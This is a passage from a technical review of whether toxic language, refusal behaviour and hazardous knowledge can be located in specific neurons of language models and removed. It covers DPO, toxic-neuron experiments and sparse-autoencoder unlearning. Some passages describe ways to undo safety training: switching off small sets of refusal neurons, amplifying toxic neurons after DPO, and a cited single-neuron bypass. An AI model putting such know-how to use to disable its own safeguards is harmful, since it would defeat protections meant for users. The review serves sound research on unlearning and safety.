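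When Dankers and Titov instead let training on the wrong labels change every layer, replacing or retraining any one layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they examined most closely, undoing it completely took 7 to 10 of the 12 layers.

All of these tests use an exact string of words or a fixed label, which is a simpler target than knowledge that a model can express in many ways. Chang and colleagues distinguish reciting a passage from knowing a fact. Knowing a dangerous procedure is more like knowing a fact, because the model could give the same steps in entirely different words, and a method that finds the neurons behind one wording might miss those behind another.

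A more natural way to plant content is to add it to the data before training begins. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this for models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions at random points, each up to 256 times. They also trained matching models without the insertions, so researchers can compare the two to measure what a model memorised and how many repetitions it took. But training could change every weight, so there is no record of where the inserted text is stored, and Hubble, unlike INJ, has no known locations to check the scores against.

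## Are there neurons for toxic or dangerous content?

Toxic language should be easier to localise than a memorised passage, because an insult is often a single word that a model rarely uses for anything else, whereas a passage is a particular sequence of mostly ordinary words. If a neuron's value vector points towards a group of swear words, turning that neuron down should make the model's output more polite and do little damage otherwise. The best-known evidence that harmful content is stored in identifiable neurons comes from experiments of this kind on GPT-2.

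### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Geva and colleagues made an early attempt to reduce toxic output by changing neurons in their 2022 paper, which read value vectors as lists of words. They reasoned that if feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words, promoting harmless words could suppress toxic ones. They searched a 24-layer GPT-2 for value vectors with top words such as "safe" and "peace", picked ten by hand in under five minutes, and fixed those neurons' activations at 3, which is high for that model. The model then continued 1,225 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text. Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity rater, classed 58.5% of the original model's continuations as toxic, compared with 30.8% after the change. The share containing threats fell from 16.4% to 6.0%.

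That is a large effect for ten neurons out of 98,304. Banning a list of offensive words only reduced the toxic share to 46.9%, so the ten neurons did more than block offensive words. The choice of neurons also mattered, since the share was 52.7% with ten vectors drawn at random from those whose top words Perspective rated as harmless. The model's perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so it became somewhat worse at predicting text.

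But this experiment doesn't locate anything toxic. The ten neurons promote words like "thank" and "should", and whichever neurons produce the insults are still in the model. Geva and colleagues point out that their method changes how strongly the model expresses information, not the information itself.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the toxic neurons themselves in the same model. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, on 561,808 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They averaged each comment's final-layer residual stream over all tokens to get a vector $\bar{x}$, then trained a vector $w$ so that the dot product $w \cdot \bar{x}$ separated the toxic comments from the others. The probe classified 94% of unseen comments correctly.

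Since $w$ has the same width as a value vector, Lee, Bai and colleagues could rank every value vector in the model by how closely its direction matches that of $w$. The top-ranked vectors promote curses, insults and sexual terms, and each seems to specialise. For example, one promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". The researchers kept the top 128 as the model's toxic value vectors.

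To test whether these vectors matter, they subtracted one at a time from the final-layer residual stream as the model generated text. Subtracting the top-ranked value vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting $w$ lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24. The direction clearly matters for toxic output. However, subtracting a vector at the end of the network differs from switching off its neuron, because it applies whether or not the neuron has fired and also cancels anything that attention and other neurons have written in that direction.

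### What preference training changed

Lee, Bai and colleagues then used DPO, the preference training that was also a baseline for SafeLLM, to make the model less toxic. They made 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. One continuation in each pair was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the other was a toxic version produced by steering the model with the probe. Training the model to prefer the ordinary version lowered its toxicity score to 0.208.

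When they compared the weights before and after training, almost nothing had moved. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier self, and this includes the toxic value vectors. Yet the toxic neurons now had much lower activations. Their key vectors had barely changed either, so their input must have. Training had shifted the residual stream by an offset $\delta$ that points away from the toxic neurons' key vectors:

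$$m_i = f\big(k_i \cdot (x + \delta)\big), \qquad k_i \cdot \delta < 0.$$

The offset builds up from tiny changes in earlier layers. Unlike ReLU, GPT-2's function $f$ turns negative inputs into small negative numbers, so most of its neurons have a slightly negative activation most of the time. If training shifts a value vector by $\Delta v_i$, the layer's output changes by about $m_i\,\Delta v_i$. Most value vectors had shifted opposite to $\delta$, so the negative activations moved the output along $\delta$. For example, if 4,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.05 and each value vector shifts by −0.01 along $\delta$, each neuron adds only 0.0005, but together they move the residual stream by 2 along $\delta$.

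Lee, Bai and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons without removing what they can do. To confirm this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the trained model by ten. The toxic value vectors evidently still worked, because the toxicity score went back up to 0.458, about where it had been before training, while perplexity stayed the same.

This reversal is weaker evidence about how DPO had reduced toxicity. Multiplying a key vector by ten doesn't change the sign of $k_i \cdot x$. By Lee, Bai and colleagues' formula, which leaves out constant terms, the neurons therefore fire on the same inputs as before, only about ten times as strongly. They instead describe the change as enlarging the range of inputs that trigger the neurons. Seven neurons can make GPT-2 toxic at ten times their normal strength, but they may not have been the main cause of its toxicity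 when they were firing normally.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's effect comes from toxic neurons. They defined these as the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched a probe, and also tried a stricter definition that required an offensive word among the value vector's top ten. In each model before DPO, they set the toxic neurons' activations to their post-DPO averages and left every other neuron unchanged. If DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, this should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does.

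| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect | Neurons under the stricter definition | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (355M) | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 59 | 19.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 7 | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 3 | 0.4% |

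The theory came from work on GPT-2 and fits that model best, but even there the toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of the effect. The larger models have hardly any plainly toxic neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has seven out of about 459,000.

The share depends heavily on how it is measured. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), attributes 31.8% of the reduction to lower activation of toxic neurons, while another, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, gives 4.9%. Both figures were calculated by adding up how far each neuron's output moved along the probe's direction, not by changing activations and rerunning the model. Still, every version puts the share below a third. Andrew Lee, who led the original study, is a co-author of the revised paper.

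The rest of the effect is spread thinly over the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction and the others wrote more, with a small net reduction. The size of a neuron's activation change had almost no correlation with the toxicity of its value vector (below 0.005 in all four models). Yang and colleagues divide the neurons that wrote less into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation is positive or negative. Giving all four groups their post-DPO activations reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models. But the four groups cover every combination of signs, so together they include every neuron whose change reduced toxicity. That is more than half of the model's neurons, so it is unsurprising that changing them all roughly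 matched DPO.

Yang and colleagues ran a better test of the distributed account, using no information from the DPO-trained models. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of each neuron's value vector. In all four models, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped slightly less with the real text.

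These results concern where DPO acts, which may not be where a model stores offensive vocabulary. GPT-2 could store insults in a few dozen neurons while DPO uses thousands of others to bypass them. The reversal experiment suggests something like this. For unlearning, it would mean that a model can become much less offensive in tests while the weights that produce the insults barely change.

Toxicity may also not be a single direction. Yang and colleagues split GPT-2's toxic value vectors into three main directions, roughly corresponding to curses, milder insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of the model's value vectors point towards at least one of these and away from another. Turning down a neuron with such a vector would reduce one sort of offensive language and increase another.

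### Turning neurons down

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, skip the vocabulary and select neurons by how well they detect toxic text. They gave each model 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and recorded every neuron's highest response to each comment. (They count any output of a feed-forward weight matrix as a neuron, which is broader than the usual definition.) A neuron's score $A_i$ is the probability that it responds more strongly to a random toxic comment than to a random non-toxic one. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give. Their method, AURA, multiplies the response of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

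$$\alpha_i = 1 - 2(A_i - 0.5).$$

A neuron that scores 0.6 keeps 80% of its response, and one that scores 0.9 keeps 20%. These factors are fixed, so one can build them into the weights permanently.

In Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, AURA lowered the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.380 to 0.173, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.24 to 6.96. The toxicity score fell by about as much in Falcon-7B, but only from 0.382 to 0.289 in GPT-2-XL. Human raters also found the continuations about half as toxic on average.

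A high score only shows that a neuron fires on toxic text, the weakest of the three senses of "stored here". Suau and colleagues also ran the control that SafeLLM lacks, turning down random sets of neurons in MPT-7B. This made the model worse at predicting text but left its toxicity almost unchanged, so the selected neurons do have some special influence on toxic output.

However, these neurons aren't a small, separate group. Setting the selected neurons to zero in MPT-7B reduced toxicity by a factor of only 1.1 at best, and zeroing more than about 2,000 made the output less fluent and more toxic. AURA turns down a much larger set of neurons, presumably most of them only slightly. When Suau and colleagues zeroed that whole set, perplexity rose above 1,000. The neurons that respond to toxic text evidently have many other functions too.

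The two models with gated layers are an exception. In Mistral-7B, zeroing a well-chosen set of neurons cut toxicity by a factor of 3.7, compared with 2.2 for AURA, and harmed perplexity slightly less. In Llama-2-7B the factors were 2.9 and 1.7, but zeroing lowered the model's average on common-sense questions by about four points. Suau and colleagues suspect that the architecture explains the difference but didn't investigate why.

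Claims that a few per cent of neurons are toxic need particular care. *SoK: a Comprehensive Causality Analysis Framework for Large Language Model Security* (2025) reports that 1.88% of the neurons in one early layer of Llama-2-7B are toxic, and 0.88% in another, with no consistent pattern in their positions. It counts a neuron as toxic if its score is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to toxicity, about 1.2% of neurons would still be counted as toxic, and they would be scattered at random.

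*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) looks for directions instead of neurons. It marks the toxic tokens in a continuation with a removal score like SafeLLM's, then looks for a small set of directions shared by the final-layer vectors at those tokens. These directions can guide a change to the model's output, but they don't indicate which weights to edit.

### Neurons that control refusal

Other researchers look for "safety neurons", which make a model refuse dangerous requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared three models before and after safety training with DPO. They ran both versions of each model on the same text and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed. Then, as the version without safety training wrote a response, they replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons at every token with those from the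 safety-trained version.

Replacing 20,000 neurons recovered more than 90% of the improvement in safety. That is 5.7% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. Replacing 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. Five training runs with different random seeds produced nearly the same set of neurons. But the safety training could only rescale activations in the feed-forward layers, so the improvement had to appear there. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training, which changes all the weights, might give different results.

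Unlike the toxic neurons in GPT-2, the safety neurons have value vectors whose top words are unrelated to safety and include food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets. Many of the same neurons also changed when the researchers trained the models to be helpful instead. When they replaced the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons in the safe version with those from the helpful version, the safe version became more helpful and less safe. These neurons therefore don't seem to be used only for safety.

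Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found far smaller sets of neurons in ten recent models that accept both text and images and have 2 to 32 billion parameters. Their search had several safeguards that earlier ones lacked. They compared requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, to make the search less likely to pick up neurons that just respond to dangerous topics. After narrowing about a million candidates to roughly 2,000, they set each neuron individually to its average activation on harmless requests and measured how much less likely the model was to begin with a refusal. They kept only neurons whose effect stood out from that of 300 control neurons. They then switched off the neurons they had found and searched again, twice, to catch backups that take over when others are off.

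Many of the neurons were backups that the first round missed, as it found only 38% to 78% of the total across the ten models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. The search found 48 to 130 neurons in each model, mostly in the gates of middle layers. Switching them off lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different set.

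Chen, Wang and colleagues needed 20,000 neurons to create safe behaviour in a model that lacked it, while Li, Zhang and colleagues needed about a hundred to disrupt it. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because creating the behaviour requires everything that contributes to it, while disrupting it may only require disabling one necessary part. The smaller sets also don't always control the decision to refuse. In some models, switching them off mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", and a judge model still classified most of the responses as refusals.

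The search was much less successful with images. Li, Zhang and colleagues paired harmful pictures with a neutral question and found between zero and nine neurons per model. Switching these off changed refusal rates on new pictures by at most 6.3 percentage points, and sometimes raised them. A model may therefore have a small set of neurons for refusing one kind of input but not for another.

### Offensive words, compliance and dangerous knowledge

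In these experiments, "harmful content" can mean at least three things: offensive vocabulary, the disposition to comply with a harmful request instead of refusing it, or hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out a dangerous procedure. A model can usually express hazardous knowledge in words that are individually harmless.

The case for localisation is strongest for offensive words, partly because of how the feed-forward layer is structured. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar output vectors, so one value vector can promote many curse words at once. These words are offensive in most contexts, so suppressing them everywhere has little downside. A probe or a list of the top words a neuron promotes can find such neurons because the words themselves are harmful.

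The neurons that influence whether a model complies with a request needn't promote any harmful word, as the brackets and food terms show. They also don't hold the content of the answer. Deleting a refusal neuron makes a model more likely to give dangerous instructions, and strengthening one may stop it from giving them without removing any of its knowledge. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) also distinguishes neurons that control refusal from neurons that encode harmful concepts, and reports that a single neuron of either kind can change what a model produces. But a neuron that makes a model bring up a dangerous subject could work much like one that makes it bring up sushi, and might hold none of the details.

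Hazardous knowledge may involve no harmful word to trace, because the danger can lie in the link between two substances rather than in either name. Suppose a model has information on 100 common substances, which form 4,950 pairs, and ten of those pairs are dangerous to mix. Each substance belongs to 99 pairs, nearly all of them safe. A neuron that promotes a substance's name therefore contributes to cooking advice, cleaning tips and chemistry homework as well as to the dangerous instruction. Suppressing the name would damage a lot of harmless text, and the model could still describe the substance in other words.

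Finding that link is much more like finding where a model stores a fact or a memorised passage than like finding a swear word. The planted-sentence tests are therefore a better guide to how well the search would work, and in those tests even the best scores missed many of the trained neurons.

The toxicity experiments couldn't have detected success at suppressing dangerous content. Their probes and neuron scores come from comments that people had labelled for insults, threats and obscenity, and their tests use raters built for the same purpose. A calm, well-written set of dangerous instructions would probably get a low toxicity score both before and after the edit. Suau and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem when AURA failed against some prompts that told the model to be "unethical" or "foolish". They suggest that the comments they used to select neurons didn't cover those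 ideas.

SafeLLM is tested on AdvBench requests, which are mostly for dangerous or illegal help. Its tracing step is poorly suited to that kind of content because it looks for a single word. In instructions for forging banknotes, that word might be "counterfeit", but the model could explain which paper and ink to use without it.

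## Why might content not sit in particular neurons?

A score may identify the wrong neurons because no neurons are specific to the content. Several lines of research suggest this is often the case. Most of this work uses simple facts, such as a country's capital, because the answers are short and easy to check.

### Neurons that follow word patterns

The "knowledge neurons" that Dai and colleagues found in BERT may respond to words that often occur together rather than to facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this by applying the same method to grammar. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", hid the word "those" or "that", and searched BERT for the neurons responsible for choosing the right word.

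The method identified the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". It identified a second neuron for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". It never identified the first neuron for singular nouns or the second for plural ones. By the method's own standards, the distinction between singular and plural is as well localised as any fact, and its neurons are in the same top layers of BERT as the knowledge neurons.

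Switching off the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to choose plural words that were not part of the search, such as "both" and "several", so the neuron does have something to do with the plural. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects patterns of word use rather than a rule of grammar.

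The neurons also had too little influence to change most of BERT's predictions. After the edit, BERT still ranked the right word higher in 94.8% of the pairs, down from 100%. Niu and colleagues also cite earlier tests of factual edits on two larger models, in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time.

Even the figure of two neurons comes from the neatest case, in which the hidden word was "those" or "that". When the hidden word was the noun, the same search in BERT found roughly 30 neurons for the singular and nearly as many for the plural.

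A different experiment used ROME, the predecessor of MEMIT. ROME changes one fact at a time by rewriting value vectors in a single feed-forward layer. An edit that really changes a fact should also change other ways of stating it. If the edited model names Rome as the capital of Canada, it should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", which Niu and colleagues call symmetry. To test whether edits carry over to synonyms, a model edited to change the philosopher Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics should also call him a linguist. An edit passed if the model gave the new word a higher probability than the old one. The table shows the percentage of edits that passed.

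| Model | Edited sentence | Synonym | Symmetry, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 96–100 | 52.4 | 23.7 and 25.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 58.4 | 33.4 and 33.6 |

Because the test compares only two words, a model with no preference would pass about half the time. The synonym results are barely better than chance. On symmetry, the model usually still preferred the old fact.

The symmetry test is arguably too strict. "Rome is the capital of Italy" is a separate fact that the edit didn't touch. A model could also store the link from Canada to Ottawa in one set of neurons and the link from Ottawa to Canada in another, and each set could still be precisely located. The synonym failures are harder to dismiss, because a field of work and the matching job title mean nearly the same thing.

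Switching off the plural neuron has a real and fairly specific effect, so BERT does keep some kind of association there. But if an edit only breaks the link between particular words, a user who asks for the same dangerous information in other words may still get it.

### Different wordings, different neurons

If a fact had fixed neurons, a search should find the same ones however the question is phrased. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, checked this on GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They took several wordings of each fact, searched for the neurons behind each wording, and computed

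$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}.$$

A score of 1 would mean that every neuron turned up at least twice. A fact counted as inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. When the search was repeated with three versions of integrated gradients, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B were inconsistent under all three.

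These percentages depend on the chosen threshold, but the scores were low even for the "consistent" facts. With Dai's version of the method, consistent facts in Llama-3-8B averaged 0.16 and inconsistent ones 0.03. Weighted by group size, the average for all facts is about 0.05, compared with 0.11 in Llama-2-7B and 0.13 in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues report a highly significant difference between consistent and inconsistent facts, but they formed the groups by splitting facts on this very score, so a difference was guaranteed.

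They then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Facts and neurons erased | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated facts kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons for one wording | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for one wording | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
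| Inconsistent facts, neurons for every wording | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons behind one wording barely changed the answers to other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording worked better, but it also destroyed half of the unrelated facts and doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are tied to the wording of a question rather than to the fact it asks about, and that attention selects which ones to use. When they reduced the attention scores at the positions that received the most attention, the neurons for that wording became less active and the answer became less probable, while neurons for other wordings changed little. Some effect is expected, because feed-forward layers depend on attention for all context. The experiment doesn't show whether attention chooses between several stored copies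 of a fact or just passes on different inputs for different wordings.

The scores could also be low because the search is unreliable. In the planted-sentence tests, integrated gradients missed most of the trained neurons in Pythia-6.9B. A method that misses so many could easily return different neurons for two wordings of a fact, even if the same neurons stored it in both cases. Chen and colleagues loosened their formula to allow for such errors, and they point out that three methods agree. But the three methods are closely related and may share the same errors.

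Their own improved method gives some support to this explanation. For each neuron, it takes the average attribution score $\mu$ over all wordings and subtracts a penalty for the spread $\sigma$:

$$\text{score} = \beta_1\mu - \beta_2\sigma.$$

The highest-ranking neurons are those that matter for every wording. Zeroing them in Llama-3-8B erased inconsistent facts for 30% of the other wordings, up from 4%. The model kept 88% of unrelated facts, and perplexity rose by only 9%. Many supposedly inconsistent facts therefore seem to share some neurons across wordings, which a search based on one wording misses. Still, these facts survived under most of the other wordings.

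### More features than neurons

A feature is anything about the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is about chemistry. A language model has to represent far more features than it has neurons in any one layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed that very small networks can learn to represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across several neurons, which they call superposition. A feature is then spread across many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other features.

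Two neurons and three features are enough to show how it works. Treat the two activations as a point in the plane, let them be negative, as they can be in gated layers, and give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The activations are the sum of the active features' directions. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. The readings are also correct when either of the other features is active alone.

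The readings are wrong when more than one feature is active. If features 1 and 2 are both active, each has a reading of only ½, and if all three are active, their directions cancel and the readings are all zero. These errors hardly matter if features are rarely active. If each one is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the cases with any active feature have more than one.

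Suppose feature 3 is harmful and the other two are harmless. The table shows each feature's reading after various edits when only that feature is active.

| Edit | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 2 set to zero | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Everything along $f_3$ removed from all inputs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
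| $f_3$ subtracted only when feature 3 has a positive reading | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 2 responds most strongly to the harmful feature, so a score based on activation size would select it. But switching it off weakens harmless feature 2 just as much, and a later layer can no longer distinguish the two features. Subtracting the harmful feature's direction whenever it is active removes that feature completely and leaves the others unchanged, which switching off any set of neurons cannot do.

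The toy networks show that superposition is possible, and Elhage and colleagues also built one that performs calculations on features while they overlap. These networks don't establish how common superposition is in the feed-forward layers of real models. The toxicity experiments are consistent with superposition, since many of the neurons involved evidently had other functions too.

The amount of overlap also depends on how a network is trained. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), changing the weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, changed the degree of superposition in small networks. When trained on data with 1,000 features, these networks tended to represent the more frequent features better, and they represented most features either almost fully or hardly at all. Superposition does not, however, spread content over the whole model. In the example,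 the harmful feature occupies two neurons, which a good score could find, but other features occupy them too.

### Recall through several layers

A fact may also have no single location because the model assembles the answer in stages. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces this process in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J. For each model, the study used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

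They first looked at the position of the subject's last word, here "Music". At each layer, they read the residual stream as a list of words and measured how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the later layers, the share was close to half. The list for "Iron Man", for example, included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". To find out where these words came from, they set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at that position. This cut the share by about 88% for early feed-forward layers and by less than 30% for attention layers. The early feed-forward layers evidently supply most of the recalled information about a subject, before the model has processed what is being asked.

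Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position next, followed by information about the subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers.

In the last stage, the model picks out the attribute needed to complete the prompt, mostly through attention. In GPT-2-XL, the output of at least one attention layer had the right answer as its top word for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The attention layers did more than copy an already prominent word, because the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words read from the subject's representation. In 30.2% of the cases where an attention layer produced the answer,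 one of its heads encoded the link between subject and answer in its weights, so part of the fact may be outside the feed-forward layers.

SafeLLM's direct contribution covers only the position where the model produces the answer, so it would miss the early neurons. Even if a score identifies them, deleting them could remove much of the model's information about Beats Music, not only who owns it.

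However, the figures for the last stage probably understate the role of feed-forward layers, because a layer can raise the probability of "Apple" considerably without making it the top word. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that reading early layers as lists of words is only an approximation. They think their results fit the memory interpretation, but with the memory spread over many early layers, which would still be a coarse form of localisation.

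The role of feed-forward layers in recalling facts may vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. A tracing method that considers only feed-forward layers could therefore work on one family of models and fail on another.

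### Layers that make up for a loss

Ablating part of a model to see whether it matters gives misleading results if other parts respond to the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. For 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's direct contribution to the most likely word with the effect of swapping in the layer's output from a different prompt.

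In most layers, replacing a layer's output did less damage than its direct contribution suggested, even though the replacement also disturbs every later layer that uses that output. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 began to promote the answer more strongly. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

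They also found that late feed-forward layers normally push down the most likely word, and push less when an earlier layer has stopped promoting it. The two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest. Ablation can therefore rank a layer that has a backup below a weaker layer that has none. Because the late layers pushed down likely words even on these harmless prompts, the strongly negative contributions to harmful words in GPT-J's last layers don't necessarily show that those layers suppress harm.

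It isn't clear why models repair themselves in this way, since nobody removes their layers in normal use. Some training methods switch off random parts of a network, which would encourage backups, but this model wasn't trained that way. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would make backups useful during training.

Self-repair makes ablation less reliable but not useless, because the repair is incomplete and removing an important part still tends to have some effect. The main results from McGrath and colleagues concern whole attention layers. They did not test single neurons, whose removal disturbs the model much less. Researchers can look for backups by switching off the parts they have found and searching again, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did for refusal neurons. But an unlearning method that searches only once may leave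 the backups in place.

### The case for neurons

Many of these objections apply to particular ways of searching for neurons, and better searches have found more stable neurons. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored neurons on more than 170,000 questions about 7,849 facts, with several wordings in each of seven languages. They selected neurons by the average and variability of their scores across wordings and languages. Strengthening or suppressing the selected neurons changed the model's answers in all seven languages. Many of these neurons were in the last few layers.

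This is hard to explain as a pattern of English word use, because the words in both the question and the answer differ between languages. But a single value vector could promote a city's name in several languages, so the neurons may help express the answer without storing the link between the city and its country.

Recent work on circuits, the sets of parts that jointly produce a behaviour, strengthens the case that content can sit in particular neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in 2026 that about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B preserve nearly all of its preference for the right verb form. Earlier gradient methods needed more neurons for the same result, so some content may have looked widely spread only because those methods scored neurons poorly.

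Neurons also have a practical advantage because they are part of the model. Editing a neuron means editing the model's weights, and finding one doesn't require training another network.

The clearest successes in finding compact circuits involve grammar and refusal. They are weak evidence that a dangerous procedure, which comes up rarely in training and takes many words to describe, has a compact circuit too.

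### Features instead of neurons

If features are directions that run across many neurons, it makes sense to search for the directions themselves. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on a model's internal vectors. It turns a vector $h$ into a long list of feature activations $z_q$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the vector from them:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_q z_q(h)\, d_q.$$

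Here $d_q$ is the direction of feature $q$ and $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises the error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ plus a penalty on the total activation, which keeps the number of active features low. For the two-neuron example, an ideal sparse autoencoder would learn $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$.

To suppress some content, one finds the features that are active on it and subtracts them from the residual stream:

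$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_{q \in S} z_q(h)\, d_q.$$

$S$ is the set of selected features and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. Because $z_q$ is zero when a feature is inactive, the subtraction doesn't affect most other text, like the last edit in the table of the two-neuron example.

In *Neuralyzing the Trace* (September 2026), Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji reported that ordinary sparse autoencoders work badly for making a model forget narrow knowledge. They trained three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, on TOFU's fictional authors, then tried to make each model forget some of the authors (the forget set) and remember the rest. Suppressing the forget set with an ordinary sparse autoencoder also substantially damaged the model's other abilities.

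They trace part of the problem to the training objective. Suppose that an internal vector is the sum of unrelated parts, that part $j$ has an average squared length of $E_j$, and that the autoencoder captures a share $C_j$ of it. The reconstruction error is then

$$L = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j).$$

Training reduces the error most by capturing the parts with large $E_j$. In the Qwen model, the three main directions of the background text had about 329 times the energy of the three main directions left in the forget text after removing the background. By this rough measure, capturing an extra 0.3% of the background reduces the error as much as capturing everything specific to the forgotten authors.

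Their alternative, SCALPEL, adds a second training objective. For each author to be forgotten, Zehavi and colleagues produced many versions of the same information, including paraphrases, short biographies and translations into another language and back. The new objective rewards the autoencoder for giving similar features to text about the same author and different features to text about retained authors or general Wikipedia subjects. One group of features captures what all texts share, and only features from a separate, author-specific group are candidates for removal. The researchers select those with the highest ratio of average activation on the author's text to average activation on the background.

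In the Qwen model, the five most selective features for each author had an average ratio of 1.9 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 24.5 with SCALPEL. Features with higher ratios generally balanced forgetting and keeping better, although individual features often departed from this pattern. SCALPEL clearly outperformed the ordinary autoencoder in all three models. It was also competitive with Gradient Difference and RMU, two established methods that change the weights. Gradient Difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set, and RMU pushes the internal vectors for forget-set text in a random direction.

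The comparison suggests that how researchers look for features matters at least as much as choosing features over neurons. An ordinary sparse autoencoder's features aren't tied to single neurons, yet they were hardly specific to the authors. Ye and colleagues' comparison also suggests this, since such features were about as hard to interpret as neurons.

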